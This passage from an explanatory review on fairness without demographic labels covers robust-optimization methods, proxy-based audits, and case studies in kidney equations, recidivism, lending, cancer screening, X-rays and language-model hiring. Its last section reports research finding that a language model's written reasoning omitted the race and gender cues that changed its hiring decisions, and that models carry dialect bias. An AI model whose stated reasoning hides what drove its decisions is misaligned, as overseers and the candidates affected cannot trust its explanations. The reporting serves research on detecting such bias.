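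1 + (number of cases) × (its score) / (sum of all scores)

so that every case counts at least once. On the Adult income data, the weights clustered near 1 and near 4. Scattered errors, such as those from random mistakes in the records, are hard for a simple adversary to find, which should make ARL less vulnerable to them.

Lahoti and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. The table gives the AUC for the worst-served group defined by race or sex. The last column shows how often a linear model correctly predicted each person's race and sex from the other features and the outcome.

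| Data | Ordinary training | DRO | DRO, tuned for overall AUC | ARL | Guesses right (race, sex) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 86.7% | 84.3% | 86.9% | 88.1% | 90%, 84% |
| Law school admission | 79.0% | 63.8% | 68.3% | 79.8% | 94%, 58% |
| COMPAS | 67.4% | 57.2% | 61.6% | 65.8% | 61%, 78% |

ARL helped by about a point on two datasets and hurt by 1.6 points on COMPAS, where race was hardest to guess. Lahoti and colleagues think noisy records of reoffending also contributed to the drop. The smallest group in the Adult data gained more, from 87.5% to 94.2%. The accuracy of the guesses is hard to interpret when one group is small. In the Adult data, for example, always guessing "not Black" would be right about nine times in ten.

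They also randomly flipped some of the true labels in the Adult data. With α_min at 20%, DRO did about as well as ARL until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, after which it did much worse. ARL also lost accuracy as labels got noisier, since neither method can distinguish a wrong prediction from a wrong label.

Another comparison tested a method that uses group labels to narrow the gap in false positive rates. The method reduced the gap between the sexes to between 2 and 5 points, but on the Adult data the worst-served group's AUC fell to 83.5%, lower than with ordinary training. DRO and ARL both aim to serve the worst-off group better, which may or may not bring error rates closer together.

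### How small a group these methods can protect

Unlike DRO, blind Pareto fairness requires that nobody outside the worst-served group get worse predictions unless that helps the group. In *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021) set up training as a repeated game. An adversary proposes the worst subpopulation of a chosen size, the learner responds with a predictor, and the adversary adjusts its proposal using a no-regret method. On the Adult data, their predictor matched DRO for the worst-served part of the population and did better for everyone else, especially when that part was small.

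They also found a limit that applies to anyone who wants to protect every subpopulation above some size. For yes-or-no outcomes, with two common measures of loss, there is a critical size equal to

2 × (the lowest error rate that any rule could reach on the whole population)

If the designer tries to protect groups of that size or smaller, the best predictor gives everyone a score of 50%.

In the credit-band example, the lowest possible error rate is 22.5%, so the critical size is 45%. A group of this size consists of the largest possible equal numbers of repayers and defaulters from each band. In band 1, for example, 140 of 700 applicants would repay, so the group includes those 140 and 140 defaulters. Across all the bands, the group has 900 of the 2,000 applicants. Its members have a one-half chance of repaying in every band, so the credit band is useless for predicting which of them will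 repay, and the only way to protect the group is to ignore the bands.

Real minorities are often much smaller than the critical size. A method can protect them only if it rules out artificial groups like this one, as ARL does by limiting the adversary. Martinez and colleagues point out that the groups must depend on the outcome as well as the features. Otherwise the most accurate rule is best for every group, as it was for A and B in the credit-band example.

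### When the learned groups match the groups people care about

Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, train a model that sorts people into groups by their features, along with a separate predictor for each group. They aim for each group's predictor to be at least as accurate for that group as a single predictor for everyone, and at least as accurate for it as any other group's predictor. Like low group-wise regret, these conditions don't require equal error rates.

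With two learned groups, accuracy on the Adult data was 83.4%, compared with 81.3% for one predictor for everyone and 80.7% for separate predictors by race. On a German credit dataset with only 1,000 people, accuracy was 74.2% with two learned groups, 70.7% with one predictor and 65.9% with separate predictors by sex. The separate predictors probably did badly there because each had so little data. Cai and colleagues report results for the training settings that scored best on their own fairness measure, which may make the method look better than it is.

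On rearrest data, the learned groups did not match race. One contained more non-white men under 45, and the other more non-white women aged 25 to 45. Accuracy was 62.0% with separate predictors by race, 62.5% with groups the researchers made by hand to imitate the learned ones, and 64.7% with the learned groups.

Cai and colleagues prove that their method does as well on their measure as splitting by a recorded attribute if the learned groups have the same distribution as the recorded ones. This is possible when the features determine the attribute and the sorting model is flexible enough to learn the relationship. Even then, training may produce a different split because it optimizes for accurate predictions. In the car-ownership example, where 70% of one group and 30% of the other own a car, no sorting by features could reproduce the groups.

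A guarantee for the learned groups therefore does not necessarily cover women or Black borrowers. Hashimoto and colleagues themselves say that DRO is unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people it protects may differ from the groups that have historically suffered discrimination.

### Estimating gaps from surnames and addresses

Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can easily check such methods in a real application without group labels. An auditor who lacks labels can estimate them. US lenders outside the mortgage market generally can't ask applicants for their race, so regulators have used a method called BISG (Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding). It combines census figures on surnames and places:

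P(race given surname and address) is proportional to P(race) × P(surname given race) × P(address given race)

Estimating people's race from their surname and address assumes that the two are unrelated among people of the same race. The CFPB used this method to support a $98 million fine against an auto lender, and critics objected that the method overstated gaps between racial groups.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains when using estimated probabilities of group membership distorts the measured gap in approval rates between groups. It compares two methods. The threshold method assigns each person to a group if their probability of belonging to it is high enough. The weighted method counts each person partly in each group, in proportion to the probabilities.

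In the paper's example, 70 people from group A and 30 from group B live in a rich neighborhood, and 30 from A and 70 from B live in a poor one. The auditor knows only the neighborhoods and their group make-up. The first two rows below use the paper's lending policies. The last row reverses the second policy, and the weighted figures come from applying the paper's formula.

| Lending policy | True gap in approval rates | Threshold estimate | Weighted estimate |
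|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the rich area, nobody in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favor richer areas, and B over A by 10 points in each area | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Favor richer areas, and A over B by 10 points in each area | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

The threshold method counts everyone in the rich area as A and everyone in the poor area as B, so it counts differences between neighborhoods as differences between groups. The weighted method gives a wrong estimate only when the lender treats neighbors from different groups differently. If the lender favors group A among neighbors, this method understates the discrimination that an auditor most wants to find.

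Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 whose applicants had reported their race. The proxy was the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract. The threshold method overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and the weighted method understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of unclassified applicants from 6.5% to 63%. The error was smaller at a low threshold because two larger errors happened to offset each other, so a low threshold was not reliably better.

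Group-blind predictors are easier to audit for gaps in approval rates. If the proxy includes every feature that the predictor uses, people with the same proxy get the same decision whatever their group, so the weighted estimate of the gap is exact, provided that the probabilities are right. To estimate false negative rates, the auditor has to know the probability of belonging to a group given both the features and the outcome, because good borrowers with certain features may belong to B more often than other people with those features do.

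### Estimating how many instead of who

An auditor doesn't have to guess anyone's group to measure an error rate. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, point out that it is enough to know how common a group is among certain people:

true positive rate of B = (B's share of approved good borrowers / B's share of all good borrowers) × (share of all good borrowers who were approved)

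In the first lending table, the lender approved 680 of 800 good borrowers, or 85%. Group B made up 25% of the good borrowers but only 20.6% of those approved. The formula gives an approval rate of 0.206/0.25 × 85% = 70% for group B's good borrowers, and so a false negative rate of 30%, which is correct.

The auditor still has to estimate B's share of each set of people. Suppose a model that guesses the group flags 80% of B's members and, by mistake, 10% of A's. It flags 27.5% of the good borrowers and 24.4% of the approved ones. If the auditor uses these counts directly, the false negative rates come out as 24.5% for B and 11.4% for A. The gap then appears to be 13 points instead of 20. A simple correction removes the error:

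true share = (flagged share − 10%) / (80% − 10%)

For the approved good borrowers this gives (24.4% − 10%)/70%, or 20.6%.

Estimating shares this way is called quantification. Fabris and colleagues trained one such estimator on approved people and another on refused people, using a small extra dataset with group labels, which might come from a voluntary survey. They showed that both estimators studied by Chen and colleagues are basic forms of quantification, and that more advanced ones measured gaps in approval rates more accurately under five kinds of data shift. Two of the methods gave precise group estimates but were poor at guessing any individual's group, which is an advantage for privacy. The experiments did not cover error rates. Measuring those in lending would also require knowing which refused applicants would have repaid.

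### How far the gap can be bounded

An auditor who has no data linking groups to decisions can only give a range for a group's error rate. In the same lending table, the lender refused 120 of the 800 good borrowers, and 200 of the 800 belong to group B. If the auditor knows only these totals, B's false negative rate could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

Suppose the auditor also knows that 90% of each group's good borrowers live in that group's own area, and that each area had 60 of the refusals. B's area then has 180 good borrowers from B and 60 from A, so the 60 people refused there could all be from B or all be from A. In A's area, at most 20 of the refused can be from B. B's false negative rate is now between 0% and 40%, and the auditor still can't tell which group the lender refuses more often. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) does this kind of calculation with separate, incomplete datasets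 by finding every combined population that fits them. It reports that useful estimates are possible even when the datasets disagree about the totals.

An auditor who knows how accurate the proxy is can set tighter limits on the true gap. According to *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025), the auditor can compute an upper bound on the true gap in equalized odds from the proxy's error rate and the predictor's results for the proxy groups. The paper also cites earlier work showing that the error in an estimated gap grows in proportion to the proxy's error and to the true gap.

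Generali Lince and colleagues prove with counterexamples that results can be equal across the guessed groups but unequal across the real ones. In a simple case, group A makes up 95%, 55%, 45% and 5% of residents in four equally large postcodes, and group B makes up the rest. An auditor who assigns everyone to the more likely group for their postcode counts the first two postcodes as A and the others as B. A lender that approves everyone in the first and third postcodes and nobody elsewhere then appears to approve 50% of each group, but it actually approves 70% of A and 30% of B.

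Proxy errors can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found that when auditors put guessed race into a regression, the estimated disparities shrink toward the majority group, even if most of the guesses are right. Chen and colleagues found that using thresholds exaggerates disparities instead. Both results can hold because guesses that are wrong regardless of the decision make the groups look more alike, while guesses based on neighborhood wealth exaggerate the differences between them.

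*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), which describes BISG in practical use, adds that when people's surname and address don't clearly indicate one group, they count almost equally toward every group, which dilutes the measurement. BISG also depends on US census tables, and other countries may not have equivalents. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) nevertheless considers inferred groups valuable for assessing fairness. They do seem valuable for finding possible problems, but much less so for proving that a predictor has none.

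Group labels that are only partly missing also cause problems. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tested audits on four prediction tasks built from US census survey data, hiding some people's race and sex. To judge whether the missing labels mattered, it compared the resulting changes with those from retraining the same model from a different random start. It also found that adjusting thresholds to reach equalized odds hurt the population as a whole at least as much as it hurt the worst-off combination of race and sex.

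### Long-run effects of unfair decisions

Decisions can also change the people who stay. A loan may pay for training that raises a borrower's income, or leave the borrower with a debt that lowers their credit score. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies such changes when the decision-maker learns outcomes only for the people it accepts. The gap between groups that the decision-maker observes then differs from the true gap, and with more than two groups, the observed and true gaps can involve different groups. The paper gives sufficient conditions for keeping the true gap below a chosen limit.

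Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer lending policy that looks more expensive on past data is also better for the lender. Their lender is group-aware and sets a separate threshold for each group. It chooses among policies that weight fairness differently, and the same policy is then applied to applicants whose scores have changed because of its earlier decisions.

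If fairness means improving the position of the worst-off group, the answer depends on borrowers at the lender's break-even point. Suppose a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, so it breaks even on people with an 80% chance of repaying. Suppose also that repaying raises this chance to 85% and defaulting lowers it to 65%. A break-even borrower who gets a loan has an 80% chance of repaying it and becoming a profitable customer, and the lender can refuse to lend again to those who default. A refused applicant comes back with the same 80% chance of repaying, so lending to them still earns nothing on average. When lending at the break-even point benefits the lender in this way for the disadvantaged group, putting too little weight on fairness leaves the lender worse off too.

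If fairness means equal burdens, the lender may raise the threshold for the advantaged group, so its gain on the disadvantaged group must also outweigh its loss on the advantaged group. In tests on FICO credit scores, policies with a small weight on fairness did worse than fairer ones when the lender's costs came only from the loans it made. Finding a better policy took more weight on fairness as the score increase from a repayment grew relative to the score drop from a default.

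A lender that counts refused good borrowers as errors can also appear to improve because its loans have harmed people. Defaulting on a loan lowers a person's chances of repaying the next one, and the lender makes fewer mistakes when it refuses people who have become clearly bad risks. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore warn that a lower loss for the lender after deployment doesn't mean that borrowers are better off.

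## What happened when group membership was taken out of real predictors?

Taking group membership out of real predictors has often left one group with systematically wrong estimates, even when overall accuracy barely changed. The best evidence that removing it can help comes from medical imaging, where models that carry less information about patients' race, sex and age tend to have smaller gaps in error rates between groups when used at new hospitals. In one case, US medicine replaced a formula that used race. In most of the others, researchers ran old records through predictors with and without the group label, or compared a blind predictor's estimates with each group's later outcomes.

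### Kidney function without race

Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. Earlier studies had found more creatinine, on average, in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR, so the standard US equation of 2009 used race as well as age and sex. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) reports that the adjustment raised Black patients' estimates by about 16%. It also reports critics' arguments that the adjustment rested on a weak conjecture about muscle mass and delayed Black patients' diagnoses and access to transplants.

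Some hospitals responded by deleting the race term, so that Black patients got the estimate anyone else would get. In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) tested this approach against a new equation. They fitted the new equation without race to the data behind the 2009 one, which covered 8,254 people, 31.5% of them Black. They compared every equation with measured GFR in 4,050 other people, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error in milliliters per minute, adjusted for body size.

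| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009 equation, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Both ways of removing race more than doubled the gap. Refitting without race only spread the error over both groups. Inker and colleagues also varied the weight of Black participants in the fitting data from 0% to 100%. This changed how the error was divided between the groups but not the size of the gap, as expected when a single rule has to average two patterns.

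These errors matter most near a GFR of 60, below which doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease. Suppose a Black patient has a true GFR of 65, a white patient has a true GFR of 57, and each gets the median error for their group. The 2009 equation estimates 68.7 and 57.5, which classifies both correctly. With the race term deleted, the Black patient's estimate falls to 57.9, a false diagnosis. The refitted equation estimates 61.4 and 60.9, which is correct for the Black patient but misses the white patient's disease. The 2009 equation could also miss disease in Black patients, as its critics said. It would have given a Black patient with a true GFR of 57 an estimate of 60.7, leaving the disease undiagnosed.

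So removing race reduced false negatives among Black patients but increased false positives. Whether that is an improvement depends on the benefits and harms of a diagnosis. Inker and colleagues point out that a lower estimate can lead to earlier treatment, but also to overdiagnosis and to patients being denied drugs that are unsafe when GFR is low. Non-Black patients face the reverse risks under the refitted equation.

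The 3.7 overestimate for Black participants is also weaker evidence against the 2009 equation than it seems. The equation had no bias in either group in the data used to build it. When Inker and colleagues adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, the overestimate disappeared and an underestimate for the other participants appeared, but the gap of about 3 between the groups remained.

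A joint task force of the two main US kidney organizations recommended the refitted equation for immediate use in every US laboratory. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, the task force relied mainly on the study by Inker and colleagues, four of whom were members. It weighed accuracy against factors such as how easily laboratories could adopt each option and how patients would regard it. It could also point out that under all three equations, at least 85% of estimates in each group came within 30% of measured GFR, which many doctors consider good enough. The European laboratory federation instead kept the 2009 equation without separate values for Black patients and recommends wider use of a second blood marker, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes.

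### A better marker narrows the gap

That second marker is cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter out of the blood. Its level at a given GFR differs much less between Black and non-Black people than creatinine's does, and the standard equation that uses only cystatin C never included race. That equation had almost no bias in either group, but its individual estimates were less precise than those from an equation using both markers.

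The combined equations did best. With race included, the gap between the groups was 1.9. Without race, the gap was larger but still smaller than the creatinine equations' gap of 7.6, and more than 90% of estimates in each group were within 30% of measured GFR. The share of people placed in the correct stage of kidney disease was also more similar in the two groups.

Later evidence mostly agrees. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found that equations using both markers overestimated GFR by an average of 1.8 in both Black participants and others. The figure for Black participants comes from only five validations, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from an overestimate of 6.1 to an underestimate of 2.6.

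*Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (2026) followed people in England with moderate kidney disease. The refitted creatinine equation was less accurate for Black participants than for white ones, while the equations that used cystatin C showed no such difference. Deleting the race term from the older equations had produced the largest error of all in the US data, but it did not significantly reduce their accuracy for Black participants in England. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of no difference, but the result fits the suspicion that the race term described Black Americans in particular studies rather than Black people everywhere.

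Researchers are also trying to use race only in training. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, built a classifier that predicts which patients will progress to kidney failure. Training penalizes lower true positive rates for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients than for a reference group, with a separate penalty for each group. They chose this measure because missing a patient who will need dialysis is far worse than a false alarm. On data from a national primary care study, fairness improved substantially for several groups with no appreciable loss in overall fit. The classifier does not use race when it makes predictions, and the theory of such rules predicts a small loss if the other features carry a good deal of information about race.

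### Recidivism scores without sex

The US federal probation system scores people under supervision with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which omits race and sex. Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp checked its scores against later arrests for 14,310 federal offenders. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarizes and quotes their 2016 paper.

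The score predicted arrests strongly for both sexes, but the same score meant a higher risk for men. Among people who scored between 10 and 12, which counts as moderate risk, 52% of the men and 37% of the women reoffended. At a given score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested for any crime and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one. The tool's risk estimate for each score is based on both sexes together, so it is too high for women.

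Officers use the PCRA to decide who gets intensive supervision and services, but courts do not use it for sentencing. Women are therefore supervised more closely than their risk warrants. The researchers warn that the same error in a sentencing tool would lead to overly harsh punishment. They recommend interpreting the scores separately by sex, which is simple because the score tracks risk equally well in men and women.

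Despite this error, women might have a lower false positive rate than men. They scored somewhat lower on average, entirely because they had shorter criminal histories, so a cutoff on the score might flag a smaller share of the women who would not reoffend than of the men who would not.

In a separate study of the same tool, covering more than 34,000 offenders, Skeem and Lowenkamp found that a given score corresponded to roughly the same chance of rearrest for Black and white people, although Black offenders had modestly higher scores on average. Leaving out race caused little miscalibration, while leaving out sex caused a lot.

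The study is limited because, as with COMPAS, the outcome is arrest rather than crime itself, and because it covers only one tool and only federal offenders. The researchers also say it is unclear whether tools that include sex overestimate women's risk any less.

Findings about age show why that last doubt is reasonable. The PCRA includes age, but a 2017 study by the same three researchers found that it overestimated reoffending by older people and underestimated it among younger ones, as Palo Alto University reports, so a tool can use an attribute and still give it the wrong weight. In Quebec, Arbour, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Traditional Risk Scores*, compared a widely used score that omits age with a machine-learning model trained on 45,535 assessments. The score's categories overstated older people's risk by about 10 percentage points. The researchers blame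 the omission of age, but also the score's equal weighting of items and its loss of much of the information that assessors had collected.

### Loans priced without race or sex

An audit of an American online lender found that group-blind pricing cost women money and saved money for Black borrowers and men. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, all approved and priced automatically. Unusually, the lender gave the researchers every feature its model used. The features did not include race or sex, so the researchers estimated them from names, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) for race.

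Their test compares the lender's profits across groups. A lender that estimates risk correctly charges riskier borrowers more, so it earns about the same return on every group. If it earns more on one group's loans than on another's, it has probably overcharged the first group for its risk. To find the cause, Coots and colleagues trained a blind model on the lender's features and a second model that also used the estimates of race and sex. The last two columns of the table show what would change if the lender switched to the second model.

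| Borrowers | Yearly return on their loans | Blind model's estimate of their risk | Change in approval rate | Change in interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | Too low | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic, Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% | About right | +1 point | Almost none |
| Men | 8.3% | About right | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | 9.1% | Slightly too high | +1.5 points | Almost none |

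Removing group membership hardly changed how well the model ranked people by risk. The AUC, which measures this, was 66.5% for the blind model and 66.7% for the group-aware one, a difference within the margin of error. The two models would still treat thousands of applicants differently, but this hardly shows in the AUC because a small shift in one group's estimates has little effect on the overall ranking.

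Coots and colleagues checked two other explanations for the gaps in profits. The lender aims for higher returns on riskier loans, so safer groups could be less profitable, but Black and male borrowers were among the riskiest groups. Some groups might also shop around more and accept only cheap offers, but the gaps remained when the researchers simulated a market in which every approved applicant took the first offer.

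The lender withheld its own risk scores, so the finding about miscalibration is based on a reconstruction of them. The finding has some independent support: among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. The test also can't detect unfair refusals. A lender that turned away minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly would pass.

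It is unknown what the race label stands for here. Coots and colleagues suggest that people with the same income and credit record may differ in whether relatives or friends can help them through a bad month. If so, a group-aware model would charge Black borrowers more for having less of a safety net. Black borrowers, unlike women, would then have a reason to prefer the blind model, although borrowers are also more likely to default on a loan priced too cheaply for its risk.

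In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (2022), Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues simulated lending under three kinds of law. The first lets lenders collect and use applicants' gender, the second lets them collect it but bars it from the model, and the third forbids collecting it. Lenders under these laws are, respectively, group-aware, blind at decision time and blind throughout. Two of the four researchers worked for Union Bank of the Philippines or an affiliated data company.

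Ovchinnikov (2022) concludes in a summary of the research, *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, that collecting gender data may both reduce discrimination and raise profits. Even a lender that isn't allowed to put gender in its model could use the data to measure bias and to change how it samples its training data, according to the Smith School of Business, where two of the researchers worked. The study simulated lenders, so it can't show how real ones would behave if they were free to use gender as they liked.

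### Cancer risk and unreliable family histories

The same feature can predict an outcome much less well in one group than in another because the first group's records are worse. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, showed this with data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. They predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years using risk factors from an existing government tool, including whether a close relative had had the disease.

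Black participants had a higher cancer rate than white participants, but they were less likely to report a relative with cancer and more likely not to know, so family history was less informative about them. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants and made no difference among Black participants. A race-blind model estimated a single 26% increase in odds for everyone and treated the absence of a reported relative as equally strong evidence of lower risk in both groups.

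The race-adjusted model added race and let the effect of family history differ by race. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the racial mix of the people each model placed in the riskier half.

| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a relative with the disease | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Did not know | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Developed the disease within ten years | 1.5% | 1.3% |
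| In the riskier half, blind model | 48% | 55% |
| In the riskier half, race-adjusted model | 54% | 41% |

Under the blind model, the group with more cancer was less likely to be in the half screened first. The race-adjusted model reversed this and was better calibrated for both groups. As in the lending audit, overall accuracy did little to reveal the problem, since the AUC rose only from 60.6% to 61.3% with race adjustment. Black participants were the majority here, but this did not protect them from the blind model's errors.

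Zink and colleagues can't prove that poor records explain the whole pattern. Family history remained more predictive for white participants when the analysis controlled for education, income and insurance and coded "don't know" in other ways. The race term probably also reflects unequal access to screening and care. Critics of race adjustment fear that it will move Black patients into lower risk categories and deny them services. It did the opposite here, but Zink and colleagues don't claim that it always will.

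### When the outcome is biased

Race adjustment is most dangerous when the model is trained to predict the wrong thing. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes an algorithm that selected patients with complex needs for extra help. It used health care use as a measure of illness, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, some of whom appeared ineligible despite being sicker.

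Giving such a model the group label would make its predictions of spending more accurate but its decisions about who is ill enough to need help worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that two groups are equally large and equally ill, but that group A's patients use $10,000 of care a year and group B's use $8,000 because they find it harder to see a doctor. Anyone predicted to use more than $8,500 gets extra help. A blind model given only how ill people are predicts $9,000 for everyone, so everyone qualifies. A group-aware model predicts $10,000 for A and $8,000 for B, so nobody in B qualifies, although they are as ill as the patients in A.

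Leaving out group membership limits the damage in this example, but the target is still biased. The features could easily include past spending, in which case the blind model also learns that group B's patients use less care. The remedy is to predict illness instead. Zink and colleagues say race adjustment may fail when a model is trained on a biased label or when it overfits, meaning it learns chance patterns in its data.

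### Chest X-rays in new hospitals

A model that reads X-rays isn't given a patient's race but can infer it from the image far better than radiologists can. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether models use race as a shortcut and what happens when the models are used at another hospital. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Each model was trained either to detect one of three conditions or to judge whether the patient was healthy.

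To measure how much a trained model had learned about patients' groups, they froze the part that turns an image into a list of numbers and trained a second, simple model to guess race, sex or age from those numbers. They then compared the results with gaps between groups in the rate of missed disease, the error that matters most in screening. These gaps reached 30 percentage points between young and old patients. Models that encoded more about race, sex or age tended to have larger gaps for that attribute, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the combinations they report. They acknowledge that these correlations do not prove that the models relied on the attribute.

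Several training methods shrank the gaps in Boston with little loss of accuracy. One of them, adversarial training, trains a second model to predict the group from the first model's internal numbers, and trains the first model to make that prediction fail. But a model's fairness in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of condition and group, the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair on images from other hospitals. In three more, fairness carried over only weakly. In another test, a model trained on images from Stanford declared sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate. On Boston images, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

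Yang and colleagues then tried several ways of choosing a model using only data from Boston, and tested the chosen models in 42 settings elsewhere. Choosing the model whose internal numbers contained the least information about group membership led to smaller gaps in those settings than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, adversarial training did best. The advantage looks real, but the tiny p-values overstate the certainty because they come from 1,000 resamplings of the same 42 settings. Only one of the outside datasets recorded race, so the evidence on race comes from a single transfer of models from one American institution to another.

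This is probably because the link between group and disease differs between hospitals. A model that has learned that older patients in Boston usually have enlarged hearts will make different errors at a hospital where age and heart size are linked differently. A model that uses only the appearance of the heart is less affected by such differences.

This is evidence for removing information about the group, which is different from never recording it. The ordinary models were never given the group label, and they had the large gaps. The adversarial method needs that label for every training image. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) found that augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images, also improved fairness and made race harder to detect.

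When judging whether patients were healthy, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, as one would expect from the impossibility theorems. Yang and colleagues add that group membership can be a cause of disease, as sex is for breast cancer, and that a model should use it in such cases.

Newer general-purpose models have not solved the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared one with board-certified radiologists on five public collections of chest X-rays. The model had larger gaps between groups than the radiologists and missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients. It also encoded more about patients' race than the radiologists could perceive.

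### What separates the cases

The quality of the other features explains much of the difference. A group label helps a predictor when it stands in for something that the features miss or record badly, such as a relative's unrecorded cancer. Where the features capture the relevant differences, as the PCRA's items seem to for race, leaving the label out does little harm. A designer can check by fitting the model with and without the label and comparing each group's average predictions with its outcomes. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this check, since it changed by less than a point in both the lending and the cancer data.

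The estimated effect of a group label is only as trustworthy as the outcome used to estimate it. Kidney researchers measured GFR directly in every participant, so the gap they found between the groups' creatinine levels is hard to attribute to unequal treatment by doctors. Arrests and the use of health care depend on how police and hospitals treat people, so a model that fits a group label to these outcomes can carry past treatment into its predictions. The case for including sex in a recidivism tool is therefore weaker than the case for including race in a kidney equation, at least within the population that the kidney researchers studied. Still, the difference in violent arrests between men and women is so large that uneven policing is unlikely to explain all of it.

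Stability across places matters when a predictor will be used outside the place where it was built. A race term fitted in the United States may not be right in England, and a shortcut learned in Boston may not work in Spain or Vietnam. These effects can also change in size over time within one place, so a group-aware predictor needs regular refitting with fresh labels, while a blind one needs labels only for audits.

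A better feature avoids most of these problems, as cystatin C did. Inker and colleagues note that wider use of cystatin C depends on laboratories being able to measure it quickly and cheaply. Lenders have no equivalent feature yet. Coots and colleagues say it is unclear which additional facts about borrowers would close the gap, or how feasible it would be to collect them.

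## Does hiding the group work for language models?

Deleting the group label from a language model's input does not make the model group-blind, because the rest of the text usually reveals the group. An employer or lender can give the model a whole résumé or case file as its prompt, instead of a list of chosen features, and that text includes the person's name, dialect, college and postcode. Whether the model treats groups differently depends on the model, the task and even the wording of the request.

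### How much the text gives away

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and turned them into 620 versions. Every version listed English as the only language, and they differed only in a few sentences about community work, activities and interests. Nine open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time. They were always right when the sentences were explicit. With faint hints, accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% across models.

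*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found that in anonymized résumés from Singapore, the languages a person spoke were enough to reveal ethnicity, and hobbies and activities hinted at gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that in German résumés written by language models, a small set of word choices still revealed gender after anonymization and gender-neutral rewriting, but ethnicity was hard to recover.

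A model that can infer a person's group may not use it. In the Sydney study, minority and Anglo candidates' scores differed by less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. But every candidate met all the mandatory requirements, and most models shortlisted everyone, which left little room for a gap. Tan and colleagues did find a gap, which favored résumés with signs that the candidate was a Chinese or Caucasian man.

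A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what influenced its decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found a setting in which Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates than for White and male candidates with the same résumés. Changing the race or gender flipped the decision for 63 résumés, but the model's reasoning never mentioned either.

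Dialect is the hardest sign of group membership to hide, because hiding it means rewriting the person's own words. Earlier work summarized in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that models described African Americans positively when the text stated their race, but negatively when only the dialect suggested it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and C., 2026) also found that models attached negative stereotypes to unlabeled tweets in African American English, and that adding the label made the bias worse. Further training reduced the bias for some traits when the model judged tweets one at a time, but less consistently when it compared two dialects side by side.

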